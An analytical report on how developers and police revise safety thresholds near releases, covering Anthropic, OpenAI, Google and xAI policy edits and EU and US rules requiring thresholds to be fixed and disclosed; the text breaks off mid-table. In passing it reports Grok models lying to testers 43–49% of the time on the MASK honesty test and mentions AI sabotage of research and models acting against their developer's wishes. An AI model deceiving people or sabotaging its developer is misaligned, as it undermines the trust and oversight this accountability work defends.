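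The laboratory was not at fault for any of this. It had reported error rates at five thresholds, shown how they differed between groups, and noted that its findings covered the algorithm and not the officers who review the matches. Its results stayed the same throughout the increase and its reversal, but each change meant that a different row of the table applied to the people in the database.

The same was true of earlier tests. Computer Weekly's *UK police double down on 'improved' facial recognition* reports that in 2023 the laboratory tested software from the Japanese company NEC and found no significant differences between groups at a threshold of 0.60, but significantly more false matches for Black people at 0.58 and 0.56. South Wales Police said the study confirmed that the way it used the technology didn't discriminate. That claim holds only while the force keeps its threshold high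 enough, and an officer could make it false by lowering the setting from 0.60 to 0.58.

### Since December 2025

Much of the trade-off came from using software that was several years old. A better algorithm tells faces apart more reliably, so a strict threshold loses fewer correct matches. Cognitec's later versions cut its false match rate for older West African women, the group with the most errors, from 1.9% in 2018 to 0.5% in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

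The Home Office chose a replacement from Idemia in an open competition that scored bidders partly on their performance in the Home Office's own test environment. The National Physical Laboratory then tested the replacement. Biometric Update reported that, over a wide range of thresholds (3,052 to 3,981 on Idemia's scale), the replacement found every person it should have found and made no false matches in any group. Results like these would give the police much less reason to want a lower threshold, although the test again used good photographs.

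A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia tests is more careful, reporting only that at some settings the algorithm is highly accurate without significant differences between groups. It leaves later changes to those settings to the police, as "a matter of operational policy". So the forces that had the lower threshold restored on the old system could ask for the same on the new one.

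The government asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to look at how forces use these searches and whether the bias had affected anyone, and the inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. Police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software. That is well above the 56% from before the threshold increase, though the two figures may not count the same searches.

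The inspectors found that some officers had relied too heavily on possible matches without enough other checks. This weakens the main defence of the lower threshold, which was that human reviewers would catch the software's mistakes. They also found that police didn't always record their searches, so nobody can say with confidence how many people the bias affected. That makes the lack of reported wrongful arrests less reassuring than it sounds.

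The data protection regulator's audits of five police forces also found weaker compliance for retrospective searches than for live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. In November 2026, the government announced plans for a new law and an independent body that could monitor compliance and enforce standards (Home Office, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, 2026). If that body could see every change to a threshold, the police would at least have to justify a reversal to someone who didn't benefit from it.

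### When a competitor's conduct changes the requirement

The NPCC had no published rule for when it would lower its threshold. Some AI developers have published rules for lowering theirs in response to what their competitors do.

OpenAI added such a clause to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires of its own models in that area. The capability threshold that triggers those safeguards stays the same. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that the other developer has released such a model, and judge that the reduction wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

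Anthropic's current policy, in force since July 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company doesn't promise to meet the industry-wide standard alone, but an appendix lists situations in which it will do more.

| What competitors are doing | What Anthropic commits to |
| --- | --- |
| None has a "highly capable" model or will have one soon, and Anthropic does or soon will | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release until it can, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
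| All those with such models, or close to having them, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary |
| One has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| One has such a model and weak safeguards | No specific commitment |

The last row follows from the others, though it isn't in Anthropic's appendix. It describes the situation OpenAI's clause was written for. "Highly capable" means roughly that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that AI was helping to double the pace of AI progress.

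Anthropic does have obligations in that last situation. It says it would strongly consider a pause even in cases the appendix doesn't cover, and it plans to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its competitors do. If it goes ahead largely because other companies' models already pose similar risks, its board and a separate oversight trust must approve the risk report, which normally needs approval only from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. In the report, Anthropic must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and acknowledge when it thinks its own models pose significant risks in absolute terms.

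Both companies rely on an argument about marginal risk, the risk one developer adds to an existing danger. Suppose a competitor's unguarded model creates a 10% chance of a catastrophe. A second unguarded model might raise this to only 11%, because most people who want to misuse such a model already have one. The second developer could spend heavily on safeguards and lose customers to the competitor, yet reduce the risk by only one percentage point. Anthropic adds that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research.

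But the competitor can make the same argument. Suppose the risk would be 1% if both developers kept strong safeguards. Once both have dropped them, it is 11%, and neither can bring it below 10% alone, so each can truthfully describe its own contribution as small. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the other developer slows this process but doesn't prevent it, because several developers following the same rule could all end up only slightly more protective than the least careful one.

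These clauses also make the requirement depend on what competitors release. Two models with identical scores could need different safeguards because a competitor released a model in between. A customer who reads that a model "meets our safety framework" would need to know about other companies' models to understand the claim. This is sometimes sensible, since the danger changes when a similar model is already available. But a developer that wants to launch has a reason to see its competitors as careless, and it will rarely know much about their safeguards.

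The two clauses treat that uncertainty differently. OpenAI has to confirm the competitor's conduct before it can lower its safeguards, so they stay in place if it isn't sure. Anthropic's commitments to delay apply only when it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. It acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to tell, and in those cases the appendix doesn't require it to wait.

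## Have AI developers changed thresholds close to a release?

Yes, several have. Anthropic narrowed a security requirement eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, which was subject to that requirement. A year later, it reworded a weapons threshold two days before publishing the test results for Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI replaced its safety framework the day before it released o3, and Google redefined its cyberattack threshold about two months before Gemini 3 Pro came out. The developers published these changes, but outsiders mostly can't tell whether the old rules would have blocked any of these releases or required stronger protections.

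### Anthropic and its insiders, May 2025

Anthropic's safety framework at the time sorted protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The ASL-3 deployment standard covered misuse by users, and the ASL-3 security standard covered theft of the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work. Anyone who steals them can run the model on their own computers without the developer's filters.

A model needed both once Anthropic could no longer show that the model fell short of a capability threshold called CBRN-3, the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) changed the security standard but not this threshold. The change was in a footnote about insiders, meaning employees who might steal the model's weights.

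| | Version 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Version 2.2, 14 May 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk that Anthropic will mitigate | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| Out of scope | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Who counts as sophisticated | No definition | Anyone with persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request time-limited access |

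The old footnote excluded employees from the standard only if they were both highly sophisticated and working for a state. The new one excludes employees who meet either condition, and it defines "sophisticated" by access instead of skill. If a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 50 have standing access to these systems and another 350 can request it, the new standard leaves out all 400, including those who have never made a request. A reader who skipped the footnote would have missed this change, because the main text of both versions lists "internal employees" among the attackers that the standard covers.

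Anthropic probably had many of Opus 4's test results by 14 May, since it released the model on 22 May. It had decided after its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to give the next one ASL-3 protections whether or not it needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tried before. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model needed ASL-3, so it applied the standard as a precaution while it kept investigating.

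In the changelog, Anthropic argued that insiders add little to the dangers ASL-3 addresses. The weapons scenarios involve many people using a model without effective safeguards, which Anthropic considered more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a way of prompting that reliably defeats the filters) than from theft. It added that few employees could steal a model. ASL-3 security also applied to a threshold for AI that automates research, where Anthropic was mainly worried about sabotage by the AI itself.

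Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticised the change the day after the release. He pointed out that Anthropic hadn't explained which systems "process model weights" or how many employees could get access to them. If most of the technical staff could, the change greatly reduced the security requirement. He also doubted that a company could protect itself from organised criminals, as the standard still required, without protecting itself from its own staff, because criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. He thought theft mattered more than Anthropic suggested, because a stolen model could spread widely even if the thieves wanted it for some other purpose, and because ASL-3 security had to suffice for every later model until one reached the next level.

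Greenblatt's most serious concern was that Anthropic might have been breaking its own policy before 14 May. If its security had met the old standard, it is hard to see why it needed a new one that week. He acknowledged that there were innocent explanations, such as Anthropic having met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep. Anthropic's policy did allow the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy to approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance.

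Anthropic's description of its security addresses the point about hacked accounts fairly well. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic had also begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The files are so large that copying them at a limited speed would take a long time. These controls apply to the insiders that the new footnote excludes, but Anthropic no longer had to show that the controls would stop them.

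Anthropic (2026) calls the change a "minor revision" in its online log of changes to the policy, but people disagreed about what it meant. An Anthropic employee later argued that it put a scenario involving the companies that run Anthropic's data centres out of scope. A critic replied that "insiders" could only mean Anthropic's own staff and perhaps its contractors.

The dispute now matters mostly as history, because Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The company still uses "ASL-3" for the protections it has in place, but no longer lists controls for future models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that some of the later safeguards the company had in mind would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that some of what Anthropic once promised unconditionally is now a recommendation to the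 whole industry. Protection against insiders is one example. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, recommends that developers whose AI can automate research guard against malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. This recommendation is far stricter than either version of the footnote.

### Anthropic's weapons threshold, May 2026

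The second Anthropic case does concern a capability threshold, the one in the rewritten policy for AI that helps to make new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic changed the threshold's wording on 26 May 2026, in version 3.3 of the policy, and released Claude Opus 4.8 two days later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model prints the old and new wording side by side.

| | Version 3.1, April 2026 | Version 3.3, May 2026 |
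| --- | --- | --- |
| What the model can do | "significantly help" | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier |
| Whom it helps | For example, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| How much of the work it covers | Creating or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | Everything from design to deployment that would otherwise take one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists |
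| Size of the harm | "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse |

Anthropic called this "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold" in the system card, but wrote on its policy page that the update "revises" the threshold to track the danger better. These claims differ because a revision can change which models would meet the threshold, whereas a clarification should not.

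A model could halve the time an expert team needs to develop a weapon without being able to do the work of the team's leading specialist. Such a model would plausibly cross the old threshold, because it significantly helps the team, but stay below the new one, because it doesn't replace the specialist. On the wording alone, then, the change was a revision. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, reached the same conclusion and called the change "another weakening". *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, also concluded that it was a revision.

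Mowshowitz slightly overstated the change when he called the new threshold "strictly harder" to cross. As the last row of the table shows, a model that could replace the specialists, but only for a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19, crosses the new threshold and not the old one. The change in the first row probably matters more in practice, because a model is likely to become useful to experts well before it can replace them.

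Anthropic argued that its past reasons for finding a model below the old threshold would also put that model below the new one. This is probably true, but it would be true of almost any weakening. If the hospital raised its limit from 2% of faulty summaries to 3%, every model that had passed would still pass. The concern is that some models would fail the 2% limit but pass the 3% one. Anthropic's argument doesn't cover models that would be above its old threshold but below its new one.

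A policy from a year earlier provides better evidence for Anthropic's account of its intent. Version 2.2 had a similar threshold, CBRN-4, for models that substantially help a state weapons programme. An appendix defined this as enabling people with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. That is close to the 2026 wording about recent PhDs and world-leading specialists, so Anthropic may well have meant replacement all along and written a looser sentence in between. However, the main text of CBRN-4 also gave "substantially accelerating existing processes" as a qualifying example, and the new wording has no similar example.

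That omission matters for Opus 4.8 because Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that it was uncertain how much the model might speed up weapons development by people who already have the expertise. The answer could have decided whether the model crossed the threshold under the old wording, but it is much less relevant under the new one.

#### What Anthropic knew about Opus 4.8

Anthropic ran only automated tests for chemical and biological risks on Opus 4.8. It skipped the sessions with expert testers and the trials that measure how much a model helps people, because it judged Opus 4.8 to be no more capable than Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model it had found to be below the threshold under the old wording. If both judgments were right, the rewording made no difference to this release. Mowshowitz, who disliked the change, also understood that Opus 4.8 didn't cross the old threshold.

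But the Mythos finding had rested on that model's limited open-ended scientific reasoning, its poor strategic judgement and its difficulty in choosing between hypotheses. These weaknesses are good evidence that a model can't replace a leading scientist, but weaker evidence that it can't significantly help one. Anthropic seems to have applied something like the new threshold before writing it down, which supports its claim about intent. It also means that nobody outside the company can be sure how Mythos would have done against a literal reading of the old wording. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* therefore questions whether Anthropic should have relied on the comparison without new evaluations.

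Opus 4.8 also beat Mythos on two of the automated tests. In one, models design DNA fragments that could get past the screening used by companies that make DNA to order. Opus 4.8 got credit for evading the screening for seven of ten pathogens, and Mythos for none. Anthropic attributed the gap mainly to its grading script, which it believed had wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos. It also said it doesn't use this test to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The explanation may be correct, but Anthropic looked for a fault after seeing a surprising result, and it hasn't published a corrected score for Mythos.

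Anthropic handled the other test better. Models had to predict how well RNA sequences would work and design better ones. The original measure was the rank correlation between the predicted and true order of all the sequences, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Opus 4.8 scored 0.786 and Mythos 0.768. Anthropic had since found that accuracy on the top 5% of sequences separated recent models better. On that measure, Opus 4.8 scored −0.029 and Mythos 0.214.

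The new measure suited Anthropic because it made the model the company was about to release look weaker. But Anthropic published both measures and explained why it had added the second. It also kept its benchmarks for notable capability on the original measure, the one that let it compare models with 57 human participants. On that measure, Opus 4.8 did better at prediction than 90% of the participants, but its designs fell short of the benchmark.

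The new threshold wording remains in version 3.4. Anthropic also still judges new models by comparing them with older ones. Its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 begins its safety summary by describing the model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. Such comparisons save a lot of work, but any mistake in the finding a comparison relies on carries over to the new model's assessment.

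Anthropic could still release a model that crosses the threshold today. It plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to give policymakers recommendations for spotting the most worrying threats early. So if Anthropic wrongly concluded that a model had not crossed the threshold, some filters and warnings would be missing. That could still matter a great deal if one of those filters would have stopped an attack.

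### Google's harder cyber challenges

Google's Frontier Safety Framework uses the term "critical capability level" for a capability threshold. Google also sets an alert threshold below each critical level, as an early warning that a model may soon reach that level. Its Gemini 2.5 models reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025.

Watchorn and Frederiksen, of the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, accuse Google of then unfairly changing its standards in two ways before it released Gemini 3 Pro that November. In September it changed the definition of the critical level. Under the February 2025 version, a model reached the level if it significantly assisted with major cyberattacks and brought "overall cost/resource reductions of an order of magnitude or more". The September version required "sufficient uplift with high-impact cyber attacks for additional expected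 harm at severe scale".

Google also changed the test. On its earlier set of 12 hard hacking challenges, the Gemini 2.5 Pro models solved 6 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. Google had expected this set to become too easy and had developed a harder, more realistic set of 13, of which Gemini 3 Pro solved none. Watchorn and Frederiksen conclude that a model that might have crossed the threshold early in the year could later count as below it without being any safer.

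They are right that this could happen, but their evidence doesn't show that it did. A model can solve 11 of 12 challenges without making an attack ten times cheaper. Suppose an attack costs criminals $1 million, mostly for staff who find a way in, move through the network and avoid detection. A model that finds the way in for free might cut the total to $700,000, but the old definition required a cut to $100,000. In its reports on Gemini 2.5, Google treated the challenges as an early warning, not as the critical level itself, so a higher score is a reason to investigate further.

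The new definition could be easier to meet in some cases and harder in others. A model that made attacks only five times cheaper would have stayed below the old level, but if thousands of criminals used it, the expected harm could be severe enough to reach the new one. Another model could make one type of attack ten times cheaper but add little harm, because defenders used it to fix the weaknesses first. The old definition contained a number, while the new one's "sufficient" and "severe" leave Google more room to decide after it has seen the results.

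Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 original challenges, so replacing the test was a reasonable response to saturation. But its score of zero on the 13 new challenges isn't very informative either, because a model able to solve one in five such challenges would still fail all 13 about one time in 18. Together, the results suggest that Gemini 3 Pro's ability lies somewhere between the two sets. Readers can see this only because Google published both scores.

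Google could have answered the charge by giving the score on each set that it would have treated as reaching the critical level. If it had fixed that score before testing Gemini 3 Pro, the harder set would be ordinary test design. Without that score, the result of 0 out of 13 is reassuring mainly because it is so low.

### OpenAI's missing category

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or lower with safeguards in place. On 15 April 2025 the company published a second version, which also introduced its clause on competitors. The next day it released o3 and o4-mini, the first models it had assessed under the new rules.

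The second version has only two levels, High and Critical, and tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It no longer tracks persuasion. OpenAI said it could handle persuasion better through its rules for users and its guidelines for model behavior, which would let it focus the framework on the most severe harms.

Removing the persuasion category probably made little difference to o3, because OpenAI's published persuasion ratings for earlier models, including GPT-4o, were medium, and the old framework allowed release at that level. But a future model rated high would have had to wait for better safeguards, and now no persuasion result can trigger that requirement. The category may have been a poor fit for a policy about catastrophes. Still, OpenAI removed it a day before releasing o3, when it must have had most of its test results, and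 published no persuasion rating for o3, so readers can't check whether the timing mattered.

Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, found a change that the company's own list of changes had left out. OpenAI had narrowed its promise to test fine-tuned models, which are versions given extra training for a particular purpose, to mainly cover models whose weights it planned to publish. The narrower promise may be a sensible use of testers' time, but a list of changes helps outsiders only if it is complete, since most of them won't compare two long documents line by line.

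A later dispute was about how to interpret OpenAI's framework, whose wording had not changed. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as High for cyberattacks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, agreed with that rating but alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework by releasing the model without the protections required at that level against an AI acting contrary to its developer's wishes. OpenAI replied that the framework requires those protections only when a model combines strong hacking skills with the ability to work on its own for long periods, and that it had no evidence that this model could work that way. It also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

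### xAI's 50% limit on dishonesty

Elon Musk's company xAI set one of the few numerical thresholds. In its August 2025 risk management framework, it committed to releasing only models that were dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Testers first ask a model neutral questions to find out what it believes, then put it in a situation where it has a reason to lie. The model counts as dishonest if it contradicts what it believes.

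Grok 4 was dishonest 43% of the time, according to its model card from the same month. For Grok 4.1, released that November, xAI reported 49% when the model reasoned before answering. xAI did not change the threshold between these releases, though the second score was closer to it.

A clear number lets anyone check the result, but xAI applies its threshold to the measured score, so a model near the line can pass or fail by luck. If a test has 1,000 questions, a score of 49% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so Grok 4.1's true rate could easily be above 50%. A cautious developer would require the whole margin of error to be below the limit.

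The limit is also very lenient. A model could lie in 49% of the test cases and still meet its developer's honesty standard, and a buyer told only that it had met the standard would be unlikely to guess this. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, so the framework's August date alone can't establish that the company chose 50% before it knew the model's score. Even if it did, xAI would need a better reason for choosing 50% than that its models could meet it.

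### How vague thresholds move without an edit

xAI is unusual in having a figure at all. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), researchers at the non-profit SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, which they based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. Almost none of the companies had put a number on how much risk they would accept, or had said what level of ability would make them pause development.

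The study graded documents rather than behaviour, so a company with a low score may be more careful than its framework suggests. The percentages also depend on how the researchers chose and weighted their criteria. But anyone can easily confirm that the numbers are missing by reading the frameworks. Without those numbers, a developer can usually change a threshold in practice without editing the text.

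Suppose a developer's threshold is the ability to "significantly help" a novice make a weapon. In a trial, novices complete 25% of the steps without the model and 40% with it. One reviewer calls the help significant because novices completed 60% more steps with the model, while another calls it modest because they still failed at most of the steps. The developer can adopt either view, and switch to the other for its next model, without changing the wording of its policy. If the policy had said "at least 15 percentage points", this result would have met the threshold, and the developer would have had to publish an amendment to avoid that conclusion.

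Anthropic's policy leaves room for judgement in several places. Version 2.2 required testers to show that attackers would be "highly unlikely" to keep getting dangerous help from the model, but the company said in a footnote that it wasn't setting pass-fail criteria for these tests. The weapons threshold depended on a list of abilities that Anthropic kept confidential, though it planned to share the list with government institutes and other developers. Where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, the company would follow the judgement of its chief executive or the officer in charge of the policy, and try to clarify the wording in the next update.

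Numerical thresholds can also leave room for judgment. Under its ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic expected roughly 5–10% of employees to work on security. When it released Opus 4, it reported 5.2%, counting "security-adjacent" roles. In a company of 1,000 people, that would be 52 employees. If an auditor decided that three of them weren't security-adjacent, the figure would drop to 4.9%.

Developers have a serious argument for staying flexible. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, specified its tests in advance. In October 2024 it stopped doing so and instead required staff to make a case that a model was far enough below each threshold. In the changelog, it reasoned that fixed tests can miss new dangers or set off alarms too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Google had the same problem with its hacking challenges. But whoever makes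 the case can choose which evidence to stress after seeing the results. By February 2026, Anthropic was writing that ruling out one of its thresholds, on automating research, required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

A developer could keep much of this flexibility by fixing its criteria for one model at a time. Before testing begins, it could write down which results would change its mind, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends, and then choose new tests for the next model. The board wouldn't need to approve every test, but there would be a dated record to compare with the decision.

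### Were the changes legitimate?

The table judges the four changes by the rules for amending a clinical trial.

| Change | Date and reason published? | Could the developer have seen results first? | Outcome under the old rule published? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, insiders | Yes | Probably | No |
| Anthropic, weapons threshold | Yes, though described both as a revision and as a clarification | Almost certainly | In part, by comparison with Mythos |
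| Google, cyber definition and test | Yes | For Gemini 2.5, yes; for Gemini 3 Pro, unknown | Old test score, but no verdict under the old definition |
| OpenAI, new framework | Yes, with at least one omission | Almost certainly | No rating for persuasion |

None of the four changes clearly came before the results, so the last column matters most. Google did best there because anyone can look up the 11 out of 12. Anthropic came close in its system card for Opus 4.8, where it printed both wordings and argued that models below the old threshold are also below the new one. It could have answered most of the criticism by adding a sentence that stated outright whether Opus 4.8 crossed the version 3.1 threshold and why.

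The public record settles some of the arguments. The text of the two versions shows that the 2026 weapons change was a revision, whatever Anthropic intended. Google's published scores show that Gemini 3 Pro did much better on the old challenges than its predecessors, so the zero is not evidence of declining ability. xAI's reported 49% is below the company's limit, though that may not mean much.

Only internal records can show whether Anthropic broke its policy in May 2025. An investigator would need to know when the company concluded that it couldn't rule out the ASL-3 threshold for Opus 4, and would need an assessment of the company's security on that date against the old footnote. For o3, the investigator would need to see any persuasion tests that OpenAI ran before it dropped the category. More evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex wouldn't resolve the argument over that model unless someone with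 authority first decided what OpenAI's framework meant.

Anthropic has shown that a developer can change a testing rule and disclose at the same time that it missed a deadline under the old one. Its first policy required a full round of testing every three months, and in 2024 it finished one round three days late. It then extended the interval to six months. Anthropic published the missed deadline alongside the new rule and explained that the tests had improved because its staff had taken the extra days. The change alone would have looked like the company excusing itself, but the disclosure lets readers judge the longer interval knowing about the missed deadline.

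## What do laws require about thresholds and audits?

No law required Anthropic to disclose in 2024 that it had finished a round of testing three days late. Since then, the EU has begun phasing in its AI Act, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws covering the largest AI developers. Some of these rules require companies to set their thresholds before testing, some require them to publish changes to their safety frameworks, and Illinois will also require them to hire an auditor. In nearly every case, companies still choose their own thresholds.

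### The EU AI Act's "prior defined" thresholds

The AI Act's "high-risk" category covers listed uses in areas such as education, law enforcement and public services, and AI in some regulated products, such as MRI scanners. Article 9(8) requires the provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) to test it before sale "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. The current text is in the European Commission's *Article 9*, and the EU's 2026 amendments did not change this sentence.

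A metric is whatever the test measures, such as the share of melanomas a system finds. A probabilistic threshold is a limit on a rate or a probability, such as "finds at least 95% of melanomas", rather than a general standard like "performs well". "Prior defined" most naturally means defined before the test. The Commission's original proposal said "preliminarily defined", which a provider could have read as allowing a provisional threshold.

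Suppose the benefits agency is in the EU and its software counts as high-risk. (It might not, because checking for missing documents is a narrow procedural task.) The fourth vendor lowered its threshold from 97% to 95% in June, after testing. It couldn't use the June test to show compliance, because it hadn't defined the 95% beforehand. But Article 9(8) lets providers test at any time during development, so the vendor could write down the 95% and test again in July. That would satisfy the wording, even though the vendor had chosen 95% knowing roughly what its software scores. Article 9 doesn't require the vendor to use fresh data for the second test or to report the result under the first threshold.

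The vendor's paperwork would make this manoeuvre easier to spot. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the provider's technical file to contain test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons", so the June report should be in the file next to the July one. The file must also explain why the metrics suit the system, give the expected accuracy overall and for particular groups of people, and describe the risk management system, which includes the testing. The European Commission's *Article 17* requires the provider to have written procedures for testing and validation. The provider must keep its documentation for 10 years after the system goes on the market, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 18*.

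Annex IV doesn't expressly require providers to document when they set their thresholds, though. They must describe changes to the system, but not changes to the test. The best proof of compliance would be a document that states the threshold and is dated before the first entry in the test log. A careful provider will keep one anyway, since it would otherwise struggle to show that the threshold was "prior defined".

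Buyers won't normally see this file, which is for regulators and the outside bodies that assess some products. In most cases the provider assesses its own compliance, as Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* A buyer who wants the dated plan has to ask for it in the contract.

### Who decides what is accurate enough?

Article 9(8) governs when a provider sets its threshold, and Article 15 mostly governs the level, requiring "an appropriate level of accuracy". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no adopted standards, guidelines or court decisions on what that phrase means. They expect a European standard on accuracy, now in preparation, to cover procedure and leave the hard choices to providers.

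They argue that one threshold couldn't work for every system, and their example of software that looks for melanoma is convincing. If a hospital uses the software to replace yearly check-ups by a dermatologist, it should probably perform better than dermatologists. If family doctors use it as an extra check on patients who wouldn't otherwise see a specialist, a lower standard may be enough. A legislator can't know in advance how the software will be used.

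This flexibility means a provider could set a very low threshold, write it down early and still comply with Article 9(8). Article 9(5) limits this by requiring the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable", and a national authority that disagreed with the provider's judgement could impose a fine of up to €15 million. But the authority would usually have to challenge that judgement after the system was on sale, without an agreed number to judge it by.

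Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 also delayed these rules, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

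So a company that starts selling hiring software in November 2027 might never have to show when it set its threshold. Lowering the threshold later probably wouldn't end the exemption, because that changes the test, not the design. A public benefits agency is better protected than a private employer, but it may have to wait until 2030 for that protection.

### Change plans for medical devices in the US

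The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a stricter version of the same idea. A company that significantly changes an authorised medical device normally needs a new FDA review, which is awkward for companies that want to retrain their AI software often. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, allowing companies to submit a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the changes it describes without a new review each time.

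The FDA finalised guidance in December 2024 on plans for changing AI devices. A plan should have three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol includes the acceptance criteria a modified device has to meet.

Suppose a company sells melanoma software and plans to retrain it on pictures from a new camera. Its plan requires the new version to find at least 90% of melanomas and correctly clear at least 80% of harmless moles, on 2,000 pictures kept out of training. The new version finds 89% and clears 86%, so it fails under the plan, and the company should record the failure and not release it. This is true even if the company thinks the new version is a better product because it would send far fewer healthy people for biopsies and miss only slightly more cancers. If the company wants to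 accept 89%, it has to go back to the FDA and justify the change.

This works because the FDA already has a copy of the criteria. The company can't backdate them or change what counts as a melanoma after seeing the score. It can still propose a good-faith correction, but someone outside the company decides whether to accept it. The invented hospital and the benefits agency's vendor had no similar safeguard.

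The plans have weaknesses too. They are optional and cover only the changes the maker foresaw. The maker proposes the criteria when it already knows its device well, so the FDA has to notice any that are lenient. The maker also does the testing and can release a version that passes without first sending the FDA the results, though an FDA inspector could check the records later. The guidance recommends including the planned changes, tests and performance requirements in the device's public summary, which would help hospitals that read it.

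### Publishing a change to a safety framework

By contrast, the laws for the largest AI developers let them change a capability threshold at any time but require them to disclose the change.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that includes how it defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general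 can seek up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's SB 53. Both laws mostly rely on the developer's own standard. The version that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have given the state its own standard, though a vague one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a template common to the California, New York and Illinois laws.

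The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show another way that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do. Each update to their framework needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. They must send the unredacted framework to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces these duties, within five business days of confirming it.

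Anthropic reworded its weapons threshold on 26 May 2026 and released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May. The table shows what each set of rules would require of a developer that did the same, if all the rules were fully in force.

| Rules | At release, 28 May | After release | Who sees the new wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
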